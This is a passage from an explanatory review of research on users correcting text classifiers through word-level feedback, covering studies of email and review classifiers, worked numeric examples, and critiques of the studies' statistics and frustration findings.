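The first problem is correlated words. Suppose the car accessories shop has a very simple classifier that calls a review negative if it contains at least one complaint word, and that "refund" and "return" are both on its list. The two words usually occur together, but each also appears in a few contented reviews ("never needed a refund", "I will return to this shop"). In 100 invented reviews, 14 contain one or both of these words and no other complaint word:

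- 8 complaints contain both words;
- 1 complaint contains only "refund" and 1 only "return";
- 2 contented reviews contain only "refund" and 2 only "return".

The classifier gets 76 of the other 86 reviews right.

| Words deleted | Correct among the 14 | Correct among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 86 |
| "refund" | 11 | 87 |
| "return" | 11 | 87 |
| Both | 4 | 80 |

Deleting "refund" corrects two contented reviews and loses one complaint, because "return" still catches the other eight. Deleting "return" instead works equally well. But deleting both words leaves nothing to catch the ten complaints. A user who marks both before the program retrains gets no warning. The crowdworkers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment worked this way, marking many words at a time. In Wu and colleagues' program, the score for the second word would have shown the loss, but the user would have had to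 trust the score over her own opinion of the word.

The second problem is the repeated use of one development set. The versions with and without a word differed by more than four points of F1 on average, equivalent to four or five of the 100 reviews. Few of the 6,460 words can matter that much on their own, so much of the difference was probably luck. Suppose that twenty words each add 0.2 points of accuracy on new reviews, but that on the development set, by chance, deleting any one of the first ten gains a correct review and deleting any one of the other ten loses one. A user who deletes the first ten will raise the development score by ten points but lower accuracy on new reviews by two.

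The practitioners' results fit this pattern, as the development score rose by four points and the test score fell by one. They said they paid little attention to the scores, rating their importance at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for the meaning of the word. But even a slight preference for deletions that raise the score can add up over 56 decisions.

The third problem is that users fix one mistake at a time. A user sees that the classifier has labelled "Fell off within minutes" as positive because of the word "minutes", and deletes that word from the classifier's features. Suppose 30 of the shop's next 1,000 reviews contain "minutes" and no other clue. With the word, the classifier labels all 30 positive, which is right for the 24 that praise the quick installation and wrong for the other six. The user saw only one of the six mistakes and none of the correct labels. Without the word,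 the classifier can only guess and gets about 15 right, so the deletion adds about nine errors.

### 97,200 simulated runs

Wu and colleagues then simulated users to test many more conditions. The simulated users judged words by sentiment alone, by the development score alone, or by a mixture based on the practitioners' answers. They deleted words, replaced single words with phrases ("destroy" with "destroy the movie"), or worked through the misclassified texts and changed words until each label was right. The texts were film reviews, tweets, and emails that might be spam. The researchers also varied the learning method (three options), the amount of data (three), and how strongly the method keeps the model simple (four). They ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs.

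None of the three ways of judging words had a reliable effect on test F1. The three ways of changing them didn't either, although the researchers had expected repairing single texts to do worst. The example with "minutes" shows how such repairs can do harm, but the simulations don't show that they are worse than other local changes.

The amount of data made a difference. A fifth of it served as the development set in each case.

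| Texts available | Average effect on test F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Gain | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | No significant change | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | Loss | 0.009 |

With more data, the classifier has already learned most of what the user could tell it, and deleting a word is more likely to remove something useful. The gain with 500 texts was not consistent, since the practitioners also had 500 and saw a loss on average. The final F1 depended far more on the amount of data than on the changes to the words, and Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling more texts may be a better use of people's time.

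The starting quality of the model also mattered. When the researchers forced the models to be extremely simple, the changes helped, but the models were still poor. The changes also helped in a pilot with five training texts, but the resulting classifiers were about as good as guessing.

These simulated users had less information than real people would. They judged each word only by its sentiment score in a general dictionary, which rates "Oscar" as neutral although the word is high praise in a film review. They did the same in the spam task, where a real user would think of what spammers sell. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the risks of optimizing a development score than about the value of human knowledge.

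Wu and colleagues propose showing users more about the model before asking for changes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite that work as a reason for asking crowdworkers about whole parts of a network instead of single predictions. *Orbit* (2024), which presents a tool for designing ranking systems, recommends showing overall results next to individual examples. Showing both may not be enough, since the practitioners had an overall score and ten examples for every word and still did not improve their classifiers.

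### Subtracting what the user has just read

Another remedy is to leave people's answers alone and change how the program uses them. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. It addresses the case where a person sees that the program rates a word as important and then agrees. If the program treats her agreement as new evidence, it counts the same training data twice.

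The program in their study predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the text of reviews. For each word it estimated the probability that the word was relevant, and users moved a slider to give their own estimate. The correction assumes that a user combines the displayed estimate with her own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. What she adds can then be worked out by dividing the odds:

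user's own evidence = odds of her answer / odds of the displayed estimate

If she leaves the slider where it was, the result is 1 and her answer has no effect. The table below applies the rule to the average answers for three words. It treats each word separately, so the figures illustrate the method and are not results from the study.

| Word | Displayed estimate | Users' average answer | User's own evidence | Estimate if the program uses the answer directly | Estimate after the correction |
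|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 89% | 90% | 1.1 | 99% | 90% |
| heavy | 20% | 36% | 2.3 | 12% | 36% |
| recommend | 16% | 74% | 15 | 35% | 74% |

For "best", users hardly moved the slider, but a program that used their answer directly would produce an estimate close to certainty. For "heavy", users raised the estimate, but the same program would lower it because it treats any answer under 50% as evidence against the word. The correction therefore reduces the influence of repeated information and increases the influence of real disagreement.

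Forty-eight university students and researchers took part, and the analysis covers 45 of them. The paper doesn't report how many knew machine learning. The program had learned from 500 reviews, and participants could rate up to 70 words. Every slider started at zero for 23 people, while the other 22 saw the program's estimates. The test measured the program's average squared error in stars on 4,649 other reviews, so a lower score is better.

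| Condition | Squared error |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback, estimates hidden | 1.749 |
| Feedback, estimates displayed | 1.744 |
| Feedback, estimates displayed, with the correction | 1.705 |

People's knowledge of words improved the predictions in both groups, and the correction improved them further for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. The gain is modest when measured in stars. The typical error (the square root of these figures) fell from 1.35 to 1.31.

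Daee and colleagues also found signs that seeing the program's estimates had influenced users. The average correlation between users' answers and the estimates was 0.46 when the estimates were visible and 0.33 when they were not. The correction reduced the correlation to about zero. But displaying the estimates had not made the uncorrected predictions any worse. Some of the correction's benefit may have come from correctly reading an answer like 36% as an increase. The experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of not counting the data twice.

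One weakness of the method is that it assumes users take the displayed estimates into account. A user who ignores the display and independently reaches the same estimate gives the program new evidence, but the correction discards it. Ten of the 22 participants said they had not considered the estimates much. Their predictions also improved, though by less on average than those of the other 12. The experiment had only one round of feedback, so it does not show whether the correction would keep working over a long session.

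### When corrections help

The results conflict less when we account for the amount of training data. Kulesza and colleagues' classifier began with ten messages, and Raghavan and colleagues saw their largest gains from people's words after seven documents. In *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (2016), ten university students without special training judged which words were similar, and their answers reduced the error of models trained on 100 reviews.

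Corrections don't always improve a classifier trained on little data, though. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the 30 learned features of small neural networks, then switched off the ten rated lowest. This slightly improved networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews but slightly harmed others trained on 100 product reviews, where even the worst features held some useful information.

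Corrections have more room to improve a poor classifier, especially one that lacks words the user can supply. People using EluciDebug removed an average of 7.4 of its ten starting words and added their own. Wu and colleagues' practitioners started with a classifier that had thousands of words and an F1 of 0.77, and they could not add any words. Their program also applied every deletion in full, while Daee and colleagues' program balanced each answer against the training data. The 20% adjustments that Smith-Renner and colleagues applied after their study, with good results, also limited the effect of each correction.

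The choice of test set may matter most. Kulesza, Wu and Daee all tested their classifiers on texts from the same source as the training data, where removing a shortcut usually lowers the score. By contrast, the gains from Ribeiro and colleagues' word deletions appeared on web pages, a source the classifier had not been trained on.

Katakkar and colleagues found larger gains on restaurant reviews than on film reviews when they trained classifiers using passages that annotators had marked as evidence in film reviews. These marks were not corrections to an explanation. With one of their training methods, the marks left the accuracy of ELECTRA, a neural network similar to BERT, at about 93% on film reviews from the same collection, but raised it from 79.0% to 94.7% on restaurant reviews. A simpler classifier, a support vector machine, gained 19 points on restaurant reviews and about four on film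 reviews, though the gain on film reviews was not significant.

Even on texts from another source, the gain depends on how many shortcuts the classifier has learned. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also trained networks on clothing reviews, which had no obvious shortcuts. Crowdworkers rejected six of the 30 features, including one that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which are common in parents' positive reviews. Average F1 rose on reviews of music, other products and restaurants, but by less than on the religion web pages, because most of the features were already sound.

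The benefit also depends on the task. Katakkar and colleagues tried the same methods on a classifier that had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and the marks brought no clear benefit on either kind of test set. Annotators had marked 80% of the vocabulary as evidence at least once, compared with 21% for film reviews. "Awful" suggests a negative opinion in almost any review, but hardly any word shows by itself that two sentences contradict each other, so marking a word gives the classifier very little information.

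## Frustration when corrections seem to be ignored

A user who corrects her own email program has no test set, so she judges a correction by what happens to the messages on her screen. Often nothing changes. Suppose a classifier has put a baseball email in the hockey folder, and she tells it that "inning" should count more towards baseball. The email stays in the hockey folder, for one of four reasons.

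| What happened to the correction | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Discarded: the program never used it | No change |
| Outweighed: "inning" counts for more, but the other words still favour hockey | No change |
| Delayed: the program will retrain tonight | No change until tomorrow |
| Felt elsewhere: other emails containing "inning" switched folders | This email stays and others move |

When a user's correction seems to have no effect, her best next step depends on the reason. If other words outweigh the correction, she can make more corrections, and if the program is slow, she can wait. If the program discarded the correction, neither will help.

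Smith-Renner and colleagues discarded corrections deliberately, as part of their experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowdworkers finished their turn before anyone retrained the classifiers. A program may also be unable to use a suggestion, as with some of those made about the paper mock-ups. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, sorted 331 criticisms and suggestions from the 13 students in that study. They judged that two common types of classifier could use only about half of them, some with difficulty.

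### Five corrections for one email

Suppose the email's score is 2.0, or odds of about seven to one for hockey, and the program applies the 20% rule to word probabilities. Each correction then moves the score towards baseball by log(1.2/0.8), or about 0.41, so a single correction would still leave the prediction at hockey.

corrections needed = 2.0 / 0.41 = 4.9, so 5

| Corrections so far | Score | Program's confidence in hockey | Folder |
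|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% | hockey |
| 1 | 1.59 | 83% | hockey |
| 2 | 1.19 | 77% | hockey |
| 3 | 0.78 | 69% | hockey |
| 4 | 0.38 | 59% | hockey |
| 5 | −0.03 | 49% | baseball |

If each word occurs once in the email, the user can move the email to the right folder by correcting five words once each or one word five times. Either way, the email stays in the wrong folder through the first four corrections. If the program displays only the folder, she can't tell that those corrections had any effect.

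Suppose the inbox also contains a hockey email that mentions an inning, and the classifier has put it in the right folder with a score of only 0.3. Her first correction to "inning" moves that email to the baseball folder. The email she wanted to move stays where it was, and a correctly filed one is now in the wrong folder, even though the program applied her correction exactly as she asked.

A correction can also have no effect because the classifier has already learned it. The students in the 2009 paper tended to propose the most obvious word for a folder, such as "enron" for news about Enron, which the classifier was already using.

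### The wall of red

Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, gave a working email program to 43 students with no background in computer science. The program sorted Enron employees' emails into five folders after learning from ten emails in each. For every prediction it listed the ten most important words, and participants could add words, remove them or increase their weight. After each correction the program sorted the inbox again and marked in red every email whose predicted folder had changed. Participants had 40 minutes to work on up to 50 emails.

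Sixteen participants (37%) commented afterwards that the program learned too little from what they told it. One wrote that "what I did frequently seemed to have little effect". Twelve (28%) had the opposite complaint, that one small change could send most of the inbox to a different folder. The researchers called this the "wall of red", and one person compared it to "1 step forward, 2 steps back".

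The way the program used corrections probably explains both complaints. It used the user's word weights to find the ten unlabelled emails that best matched the user's words, then added those emails to the training examples with the matching labels. The weights did not go directly into its naive Bayes classifier. A new word would therefore have changed nothing if the same ten emails still matched best, but if it brought in ten different emails, it would have changed a large part of the training data, since the classifier had started with only 50 examples.

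The classifier was also unstable at that size. The researchers took one participant's classifier and added correctly labelled emails one at a time, with no word corrections. Its accuracy swung widely until it had about 70 examples. At the 51st, it stopped recognising nearly all the emails in one folder. Every participant's classifier went through a similar period, and the session began at 50 examples, so accuracy could drop sharply even after a faultless correction.

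People who reported more frustration or found it harder to give feedback were more likely to comment on how the program learned. The analysis combined complaints about too little change with complaints about too much, so it doesn't show which bothered people more. Average frustration was near the middle of the five-point scale. Students with higher grades were more frustrated, though grades accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that these students may have understood how to correct the program and resented it more when their changes had little effect.

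The researchers' earlier study, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007), used paper mock-ups. By contrast, only two of the about 500 remarks classified from its 13 participants expressed an expectation about how the program should behave. Nobody applied the participants' corrections during the session, so they had no response to wait for. The two studies collected comments in different ways, but it seems likely that people start expecting a program to follow their corrections once it reacts to them at all.

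### "Why didn't it change it?"

Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, built their next email program to follow corrections more literally. Users could drag a bar for each word between "required" and "forbidden" for a folder, and the program set the word's weight almost exactly where they left the bar. The researchers rejected the 2008 method because it mixes the user's weight with the classifier's own. They reasoned, but did not test, that with bars on the screen this mixing could frustrate people by making the program appear to disobey.

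The program could also answer nine questions about its behaviour, including why a message had not changed after the user's recent corrections and why so many messages had turned red.

Eleven pairs of students, again without computer science backgrounds, sorted a shared inbox for 40 minutes while talking to each other. The pairs got stuck an average of 29 times per session, with a range of 7 to 66. In 41% of cases, the pair did not know which word or message to change. In 29%, they did not understand how a change would affect the rest of the program, or why a change had the effect it did. One participant made "resume" a required word, asked "Why didn't it change it?", and suggested trying "university" next.

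The program had set the weight as the participant asked. But it used about 16,000 words, and Kulesza and colleagues note that changing the weight of many of them has little or no effect on a prediction. People therefore still wondered why nothing had happened, even though the program had applied every correction exactly.

Pairs that got stuck on the effects of a change didn't usually give up. About 65% of the time, they next spotted an error or proposed a fix. The researchers counted obstacles but reported no frustration ratings, so these pairs may have been more puzzled than annoyed.

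Pairs who carefully taught the classifier about one folder at a time had a different problem. As that folder filled up, the classifier began to assign most of the remaining inbox to it, including emails that belonged in other folders. It had so few training examples from the smaller folders that it required new emails to match them almost exactly, and correcting the words for those folders could make this worse.

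### Is it worse than never being asked?

The email studies cannot show whether ignored corrections frustrate people more than having no way to make any, because everyone in them could give feedback. Testing this would require comparing people who have no controls with people who see their corrections fail.

One group in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment could not give corrections. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude from that experiment that showing people an explanation without letting them respond is generally the most frustrating arrangement. This does not contradict the claim that people get frustrated when their corrections seem to be ignored, because the participants who gave corrections had been told that these would count. The result leaves open how they would have felt if they had seen their corrections ignored.

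The best support for the claim comes from research on people working with other people. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* describes two psychological studies, one of teams with a leader and one of decision-making procedures that gave people a say. People were more trusting when their input was taken into account. In both studies, giving input lowered their trust if the input was then ignored.

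The paper offers this as a reason to expect a similar effect with machines. An important difference is that a leader who asks for advice and then disregards it has chosen to, and people may reasonably resent that choice. Nobody makes such a choice when fifty other words outweigh "inning", although a user who can't see those words may feel just as slighted. The studies of teams also measured trust, and a person can lose trust in a program without being frustrated by it.

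### Evidence from topic models

In *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner (2020) separated slow updates, ignored requests and unrequested changes, but in topic models instead of classifiers. A topic model looks for groups of words that tend to occur together in unlabeled documents. In airline complaints, for example, one topic might be "delayed", "gate" and "hours". Users can refine a topic by adding words, reordering its words, or splitting it in two.

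In a first study of twelve people, some disliked the model's unexpected behaviour and others welcomed it. Renner suspected that some participants trusted the system too much or had too little confidence in themselves. Such people might not be frustrated when a correction failed, because they would assume the mistake was their own.

In the second study, 100 people each organised documents with one of three versions of the system. The versions differed in how closely they followed a request, how much else they changed, and how long they took. People disliked slow updates most, followed by the system's failure to do as they had asked. They disagreed about unrequested changes, since some liked the interesting information these brought up.

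Although the versions differed measurably in all three respects, participants' perceptions differed only in whether the system had followed their requests. The versions differed in how well they carried out requests to add a word, reorder words, create a topic and split a topic, but participants' ratings reflected the difference only for adding and reordering words. People may find it easier to check requests about particular words, which are the kind users make when they correct a text classifier.

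Users' mixed reaction to unrequested changes in topic models probably won't carry over to text classifiers. A topic model has no correct answer, so a surprising new grouping can be useful, whereas moving a correctly sorted email to the wrong folder only adds an error. Users' dislike of slow updates may matter more for large neural networks, which can take a long time to retrain, than for naive Bayes classifiers, which update almost at once.

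### Showing smaller changes

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing people the effects of their corrections in small steps and in real time. The 2008 program did show effects immediately, which produced the wall of red, but it marked only the emails that had changed folders. An email with a score of 2.0 would have shown no sign that its score was changing until the fifth correction, while every borderline email was marked after the first.

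EluciDebug's arrows would show users when other words outweigh their correction, but its experiment did not test the arrows separately. The 2009 program had a similar arrow, which showed how far the open email leaned towards each of two folders, but its users still had trouble with the effects of their changes.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed instead calculating in advance which words could change a prediction and hiding the rest. This would save people from making pointless corrections, but it could hide too much. Under the 20% rule, no single correction can move the email with a score of 2.0, so a program that showed only words able to change the folder by themselves would show none for that email. It could also hide a word that makes no difference to one email but may decide the folder for another.

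### Undo

The 2008 program had an undo button, which participants used for 1.32% of their changes to words. They made about 116 such changes each, so they used it once or twice per person on average. They were more likely to use it after a change that moved many emails to the wrong folders, which suggests they recognised the damage when they could see it. Seven people still wrote that they needed a way to make the program unlearn something.

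The undo button reversed only the previous action, which is little help to someone who discovers a mistake ten corrections later. Even an unlimited undo like EluciDebug's helps only when a correction has unwanted effects, so someone whose correction seemed to do nothing has no reason to use it.

### The cost of obeying

The most direct remedy is to make the program follow users' corrections. Stumpf and colleagues (2009) tested a strict and a loose way of applying the corrections collected in the paper mock-up study. The strict method removed every word that a participant had rejected or wanted to count for less. It also pushed the classifier to treat each promoted word as a sign of the chosen folder, and as a better sign than the ten most informative words the participant had not picked. The loose method was a version of the one in the 2008 program, which used the participant's words to label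 more emails.

They compared both with a classifier that used only the participants' folder choices, and tested all of them on 371 emails from two folders. With corrections to word-level explanations, the strict method was 5% less accurate on average than using the folder choices alone, and it did better for only three of the 13 participants. Changing how strictly the program enforced the corrections made very little difference. The loose method was more accurate than the folder choices alone for 11 of the 13. (It also learned from unlabelled emails, which the strict method did not, so its advantage may not come only from taking the corrections less literally.)

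The designer's choice is awkward because the loose method improved accuracy more, but the students who complained in 2008 that the program learned too little were using a version of it.

Even the loose method can make a classifier much less accurate. In the 2008 study, the researchers compared each participant's corrected classifier with one trained on the same emails with the original owners' folder choices and no word corrections. The corrected classifier was more accurate for 60% of participants, and the changes ranged from a 46% loss to a 54% gain. Participants put only 64.2% of the emails in the folder the owner had chosen, though they would presumably have done better with their own mail.

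How much a program should obey depends on how often users are right and how far each correction reaches. In the study with paper mock-ups, participants overruled the classifier's choice of folder on 28% of the emails. They were right on 22% and wrong on 6%, or nearly four good decisions for every bad one. Obeying them all is worthwhile as long as

harm from an average bad correction < (22/6) × benefit from an average good one

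The factor is about 3.7. By this standard, correcting a label is fairly safe because it concerns one email. Correcting a word is riskier because some words are much more common than others. Suppose a user makes four good corrections to rare words, each fixing two emails, and one bad correction to "please" that misfiles twenty. Four of her five corrections were right, but the program now makes twelve more mistakes than before.

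Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest letting people check and change their feedback before the program applies it. With a preview, the user could see that her change to "please" would move twenty emails, and look at a few of them first. This would work only if she paid attention to the preview, and the practitioners in Wu and colleagues' study mostly relied on a word's meaning even when the screen showed a score for its effect.

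According to the same survey, developers can avoid raising expectations that the program will change by collecting corrections in a separate questionnaire and not telling people that the explanations come from a program already in use. That would suit a shop that pays crowdworkers to check its review classifier, but it doesn't help someone correcting her own email program, because she will see the same misplaced message the next time she opens the folder.

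## Explanations with and without a chance to give feedback

A classifier can explain its predictions, accept corrections from users, do both, or do neither. Smith-Renner and colleagues tried every combination in their 2020 experiments with hockey and baseball emails, but they never applied the feedback during a session.

### Six groups and two classifiers

The researchers recruited 180 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States for each experiment. More than 70% said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each worker reviewed 20 emails along with the classifier's predictions, and half also saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. A third of the workers could not give feedback, a third gave instance-level feedback, and a third gave feature-level feedback by naming three useful words per email. Combining the explanation and feedback conditions produced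 six groups of about 30 people.

All the workers also told the researchers which sport each email was about. They were wrong only 1% of the time, so they could easily spot the classifier's mistakes. These answers did not go to the classifier, but some workers in the groups that couldn't give feedback may have thought they did.

Both classifiers were naive Bayes models. The weak one was trained on 16 emails and correctly classified 76.5% of the test emails and 15 of the 20 that participants saw. The strong one was trained on 200 emails and correctly classified 94.4% of the test emails and 18 of the 20. Afterwards, participants rated statements about the classifier on seven-point scales. The first experiment had usable answers from 178 people and the second from all 180.

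### The weak classifier

The table shows how many people in each group agreed, at least slightly, that they would be frustrated using the weak classifier, would trust it and would use it.

| Feedback | Explanation | Frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| None | yes | 73% | 30% | 37% |
| Instance-level | no | 27% | 73% | 77% |
| Instance-level | yes | 62% | 38% | 38% |
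| Feature-level | no | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Feature-level | yes | 48% | 45% | 48% |

Explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the classifier. The chance to give feedback had the opposite effects. These differences were statistically significant, except that instance-level feedback did not clearly make people more willing to use the classifier.

People's comments suggest that the explanations drew attention to how poor the classifier was. When giving reasons for their frustration ratings, 81% of those who saw explanations said the classifier was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. (The paper's overall figure of 40% is too low to fit those two, so the researchers may have merged some categories.) People without explanations complained about the number of mistakes, while people with explanations complained about the words.

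Some of those complaints may have come from misreading the highlighted words, which could favour either sport. In Roger's email, the display would highlight "inning" even though the classifier predicted hockey, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "inning" as a hockey word. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have added to the frustration. It would have happened less often with the strong classifier, which was more confident about most emails.

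Participants who gave feature-level feedback also could not reject a highlighted word that annoyed them, which may be one reason explanations frustrated people even when they could give feedback.

The results for perceived accuracy are inconsistent. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that people who gave feature-level feedback trusted the weak classifier more than people who gave none, but rated it as significantly less accurate. Yet the researchers introduce these results by saying that feedback made people think the classifier was more accurate. Their chart also shows that 85% of the feature-level participants agreed that the classifier could tell the sports apart, compared with 80% of those without feedback. The average rating could still have been lower if fewer people agreed strongly, but the finding is less certain than its p-value suggests. Explanations had no significant effect on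 perceived accuracy.

### Does an explanation do extra harm without feedback?

The group that saw explanations but couldn't give feedback was the most frustrated, at 73%. This could be because people find an explanation particularly annoying when they can't respond to it, and the researchers had expected something like this.

But the same group would come last if explanations and the lack of feedback each frustrated people independently. The significant results for the weak classifier are main effects, which means that each one is an average over the other factor. The main effect of explanations compares everyone who saw them with everyone who did not, whatever feedback they could give. Extra harm would appear as an interaction, where the effect of an explanation depends on whether the person can give feedback:

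extra harm = (effect of explanations without feedback) − (effect of explanations with feedback)

Without feedback, explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%. With feature-level feedback they raised it by 25 points, and with instance-level feedback by 35. The extra harm is therefore 23 − 25 = −2 points in one comparison and 23 − 35 = −12 in the other. If anything, explanations did slightly less harm when people could not respond. The researchers' tests found no significant interaction for frustration, trust or willingness to use the classifier. (The paper prints p = .094 for frustration, but the test statistic of 0.06 gives a value of about .94.)

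For designers, adding feedback to explanations may not be enough to prevent frustration. In this experiment, people who had both explanations and feature-level feedback were about as frustrated (48%) as people who had neither (50%). The least frustrated group gave feature-level feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues still recommend offering the two together, partly because explanations can show people what needs fixing.

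The experiment was too small to rule out extra harm. With about 30 people per group, a rough 95% interval for the −2-point figure runs from −35 to +32. The full seven-point ratings contain more information than these percentages, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate interaction.

### The strong classifier

People were much less frustrated with the strong classifier, and neither explanations nor feedback made a significant difference to frustration.

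| Feedback | Explanation | Frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 7% | 90% | 87% |
| None | yes | 23% | 73% | 80% |
| Instance-level | no | 20% | 70% | 83% |
| Instance-level | yes | 27% | 77% | 73% |
| Feature-level | no | 20% | 63% | 67% |
| Feature-level | yes | 10% | 83% | 90% |

Explanations and feedback did interact in their effect on trust (p = .004). Explanations lowered the share of users who trusted the classifier by 17 percentage points when users could give no feedback, and raised it by 20 points when users gave feature-level feedback. This pattern would be expected if explanations did extra harm without feedback.

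But a significant interaction does not show which groups differ. Six groups make 15 possible pairs. If each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Researchers apply a stricter standard when they compare many pairs, and only one pair met it. Among people who saw no explanations, those who gave feature-level feedback trusted the classifier less than those who gave none (63% against 90%). Among people who gave no feedback, trust was also lower with explanations than without (73% against 90%). That difference would have been direct evidence of harm from explanations without feedback, but it did not meet the standard.

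In their discussion, Smith-Renner and colleagues describe the result differently, as a loss of trust when people are asked for detailed feedback without an explanation rather than with one. That would be the difference between 63% and 83%, which they do not report as significant. Their advice not to ask people for words without giving an explanation may be sound, but it rests on the overall pattern, not on a direct comparison. Willingness to use the classifier also showed an interaction, but no pair of groups differed significantly.

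The statistical method is another reason for caution. Both experiments used the aligned rank transform, which, according to the University of Washington's *ARTool* page, removes from the ratings every effect except the one being tested, ranks what is left, and runs a standard analysis on the ranks. Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, point to evidence that it may give too many false positives, including with discrete data such as seven-point ratings. The main effect of explanations on frustration with the weak classifier is large enough to see without the transform, since 61% of people with explanations were frustrated and 33% of those without. The interaction on trust in the strong classifier is less obvious and needs repeating with another test.

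### Expecting the classifier to correct itself

The researchers had promised an update to participants who gave feedback, so these participants had good reason to expect an improvement, while the others had none. Yet 47% of participants who gave no feedback thought the weak classifier would do better on another set of emails, compared with 59% of those who gave instance-level feedback and 76% of those who gave feature-level feedback. For the strong classifier, the figures were 52%, 52% and 90%, respectively.

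Participants also predicted how the classifier would now label four emails. One was an email from the session that the weak classifier had put in the wrong folder. The table shows how many participants thought the classifier would now label that email correctly.

| Feedback | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% |
| Instance-level | 80% | 86% |
| Feature-level | 90% | 73% |

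Overall, 53% of the people who had given no feedback expected the classifier to have corrected its mistake. Some of them may have forgotten the mistake and simply named the right sport, without believing that the classifier corrects itself. But 17 of the 60 wrote that the classifier would learn from its mistakes or described some other misconception about how it learns. One participant in the second experiment wrote that "the machine gains consciousness". Only 13% of those without feedback in the first experiment pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

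People have some reason to expect a program to improve with use, since some programs do learn from what their users do. But users can't tell from the screen whether a particular program does. Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers to make clear what happens to feedback and how accurate the classifier could become, and to avoid implying that it is learning when it is not.

Another email in the test was similar, but not identical, to one the weak classifier had got wrong. Renner explains in her dissertation that people who had corrected labels had reason to expect the classifier to get the original email right, whereas people who had supplied words could expect it to get the similar one right too. But the kind of feedback people had given made no visible difference to what they predicted for the two emails. They seem to have expected the classifier to improve in general, with little idea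 of which emails a correction would affect.

The researchers thought explanations would raise expectations, because a person who can explain a mistake usually learns from it. Neither experiment showed this effect. Among people who gave no feedback on the weak classifier, 43% of those who saw explanations expected the mistake to disappear, compared with 63% of those who didn't. The difference is only six people, and the paper reports no test of it, but explanations could plausibly lower expectations. One participant who had seen them reasoned that a classifier that kept using the same words would keep making as many errors.

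Almost everyone wanted to be able to give feedback. On average, participants rated their agreement that this was important at 6.4 out of 7 for the weak classifier and 6.3 for the strong one, with no significant differences between groups. In Settles and Zhu's experiment, however, more than a third of the crowdworkers who could type in words never did. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' second experiment, 17 people who could only correct labels called their feedback inadequate, and many said they would have preferred to tell the classifier why it was wrong.

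### What the feedback was worth

After the sessions, the researchers applied each person's feedback to a copy of the classifier. For instance-level feedback, they added the 20 labelled emails to the training data. For feature-level feedback, they used the 20% rule.

| Average accuracy | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After instance-level feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
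| After feature-level feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Twenty new labels more than doubled the weak classifier's training data, from 16 emails to 36, but increased the strong classifier's by only a tenth. Naming words removed about 41% of the weak classifier's errors, compared with 30% for labelling, and about 25% of the strong one's, compared with 13%. But naming three words probably takes longer than confirming a label, and the paper doesn't report how long each group took. A person who spent the same time on labels alone might have done as well. The test emails also came from the same collection as the training emails, so the figures don't show whether the feedback reduced the classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

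Explanations made almost no difference to the value of the feedback. The gains with and without them were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They did affect which words people chose. This is the share of people's words that were also among the classifier's own top three for the email:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | 21% | 28% |
| Strong classifier | 40% | 52% |

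The first column shows how often people chose the classifier's words without seeing them. The increase in the second column looks like anchoring. Each person named about 60 words, so seeing the explanations led people to share about four more words with the weak classifier and seven more with the strong one. These extra words were too few to do noticeable damage, and many of the words shared with the strong classifier were probably good.

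The lack of any benefit is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that explanations can show people how to fix a classifier. But their task gave explanations little chance to help. A person can find three good baseball words just by reading the email, but she wouldn't know to remove Roger's name unless she knew that the classifier relied on it. The result therefore doesn't apply to systems in which people delete words.

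### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With the weak classifier, explanations lowered people's trust but did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was. People seem to have been reacting to the classifier's reasons as well as its answers, but its answers were often wrong too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) separated them with an artificial task. The 106 participants were recruited through Facebook and a forum for computer science students, so not all of them were lay users. They saw 30 black-and-white images of three by three pixels and knew that an image was positive if both top corners were white. A simulated AI classified half of the first ten images correctly, 70% or 75% of the next ten (the paper gives both figures), and all of the last ten.

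All three groups saw the correct labels and the same answers from the AI. Two of the groups also saw red dots on the two pixels that had supposedly mattered most. For one of these groups, the dots settled on the two top corners, which suggested that the AI had learned the right rule. For the other, they settled on the two top right pixels, which suggested that it had learned a wrong one.

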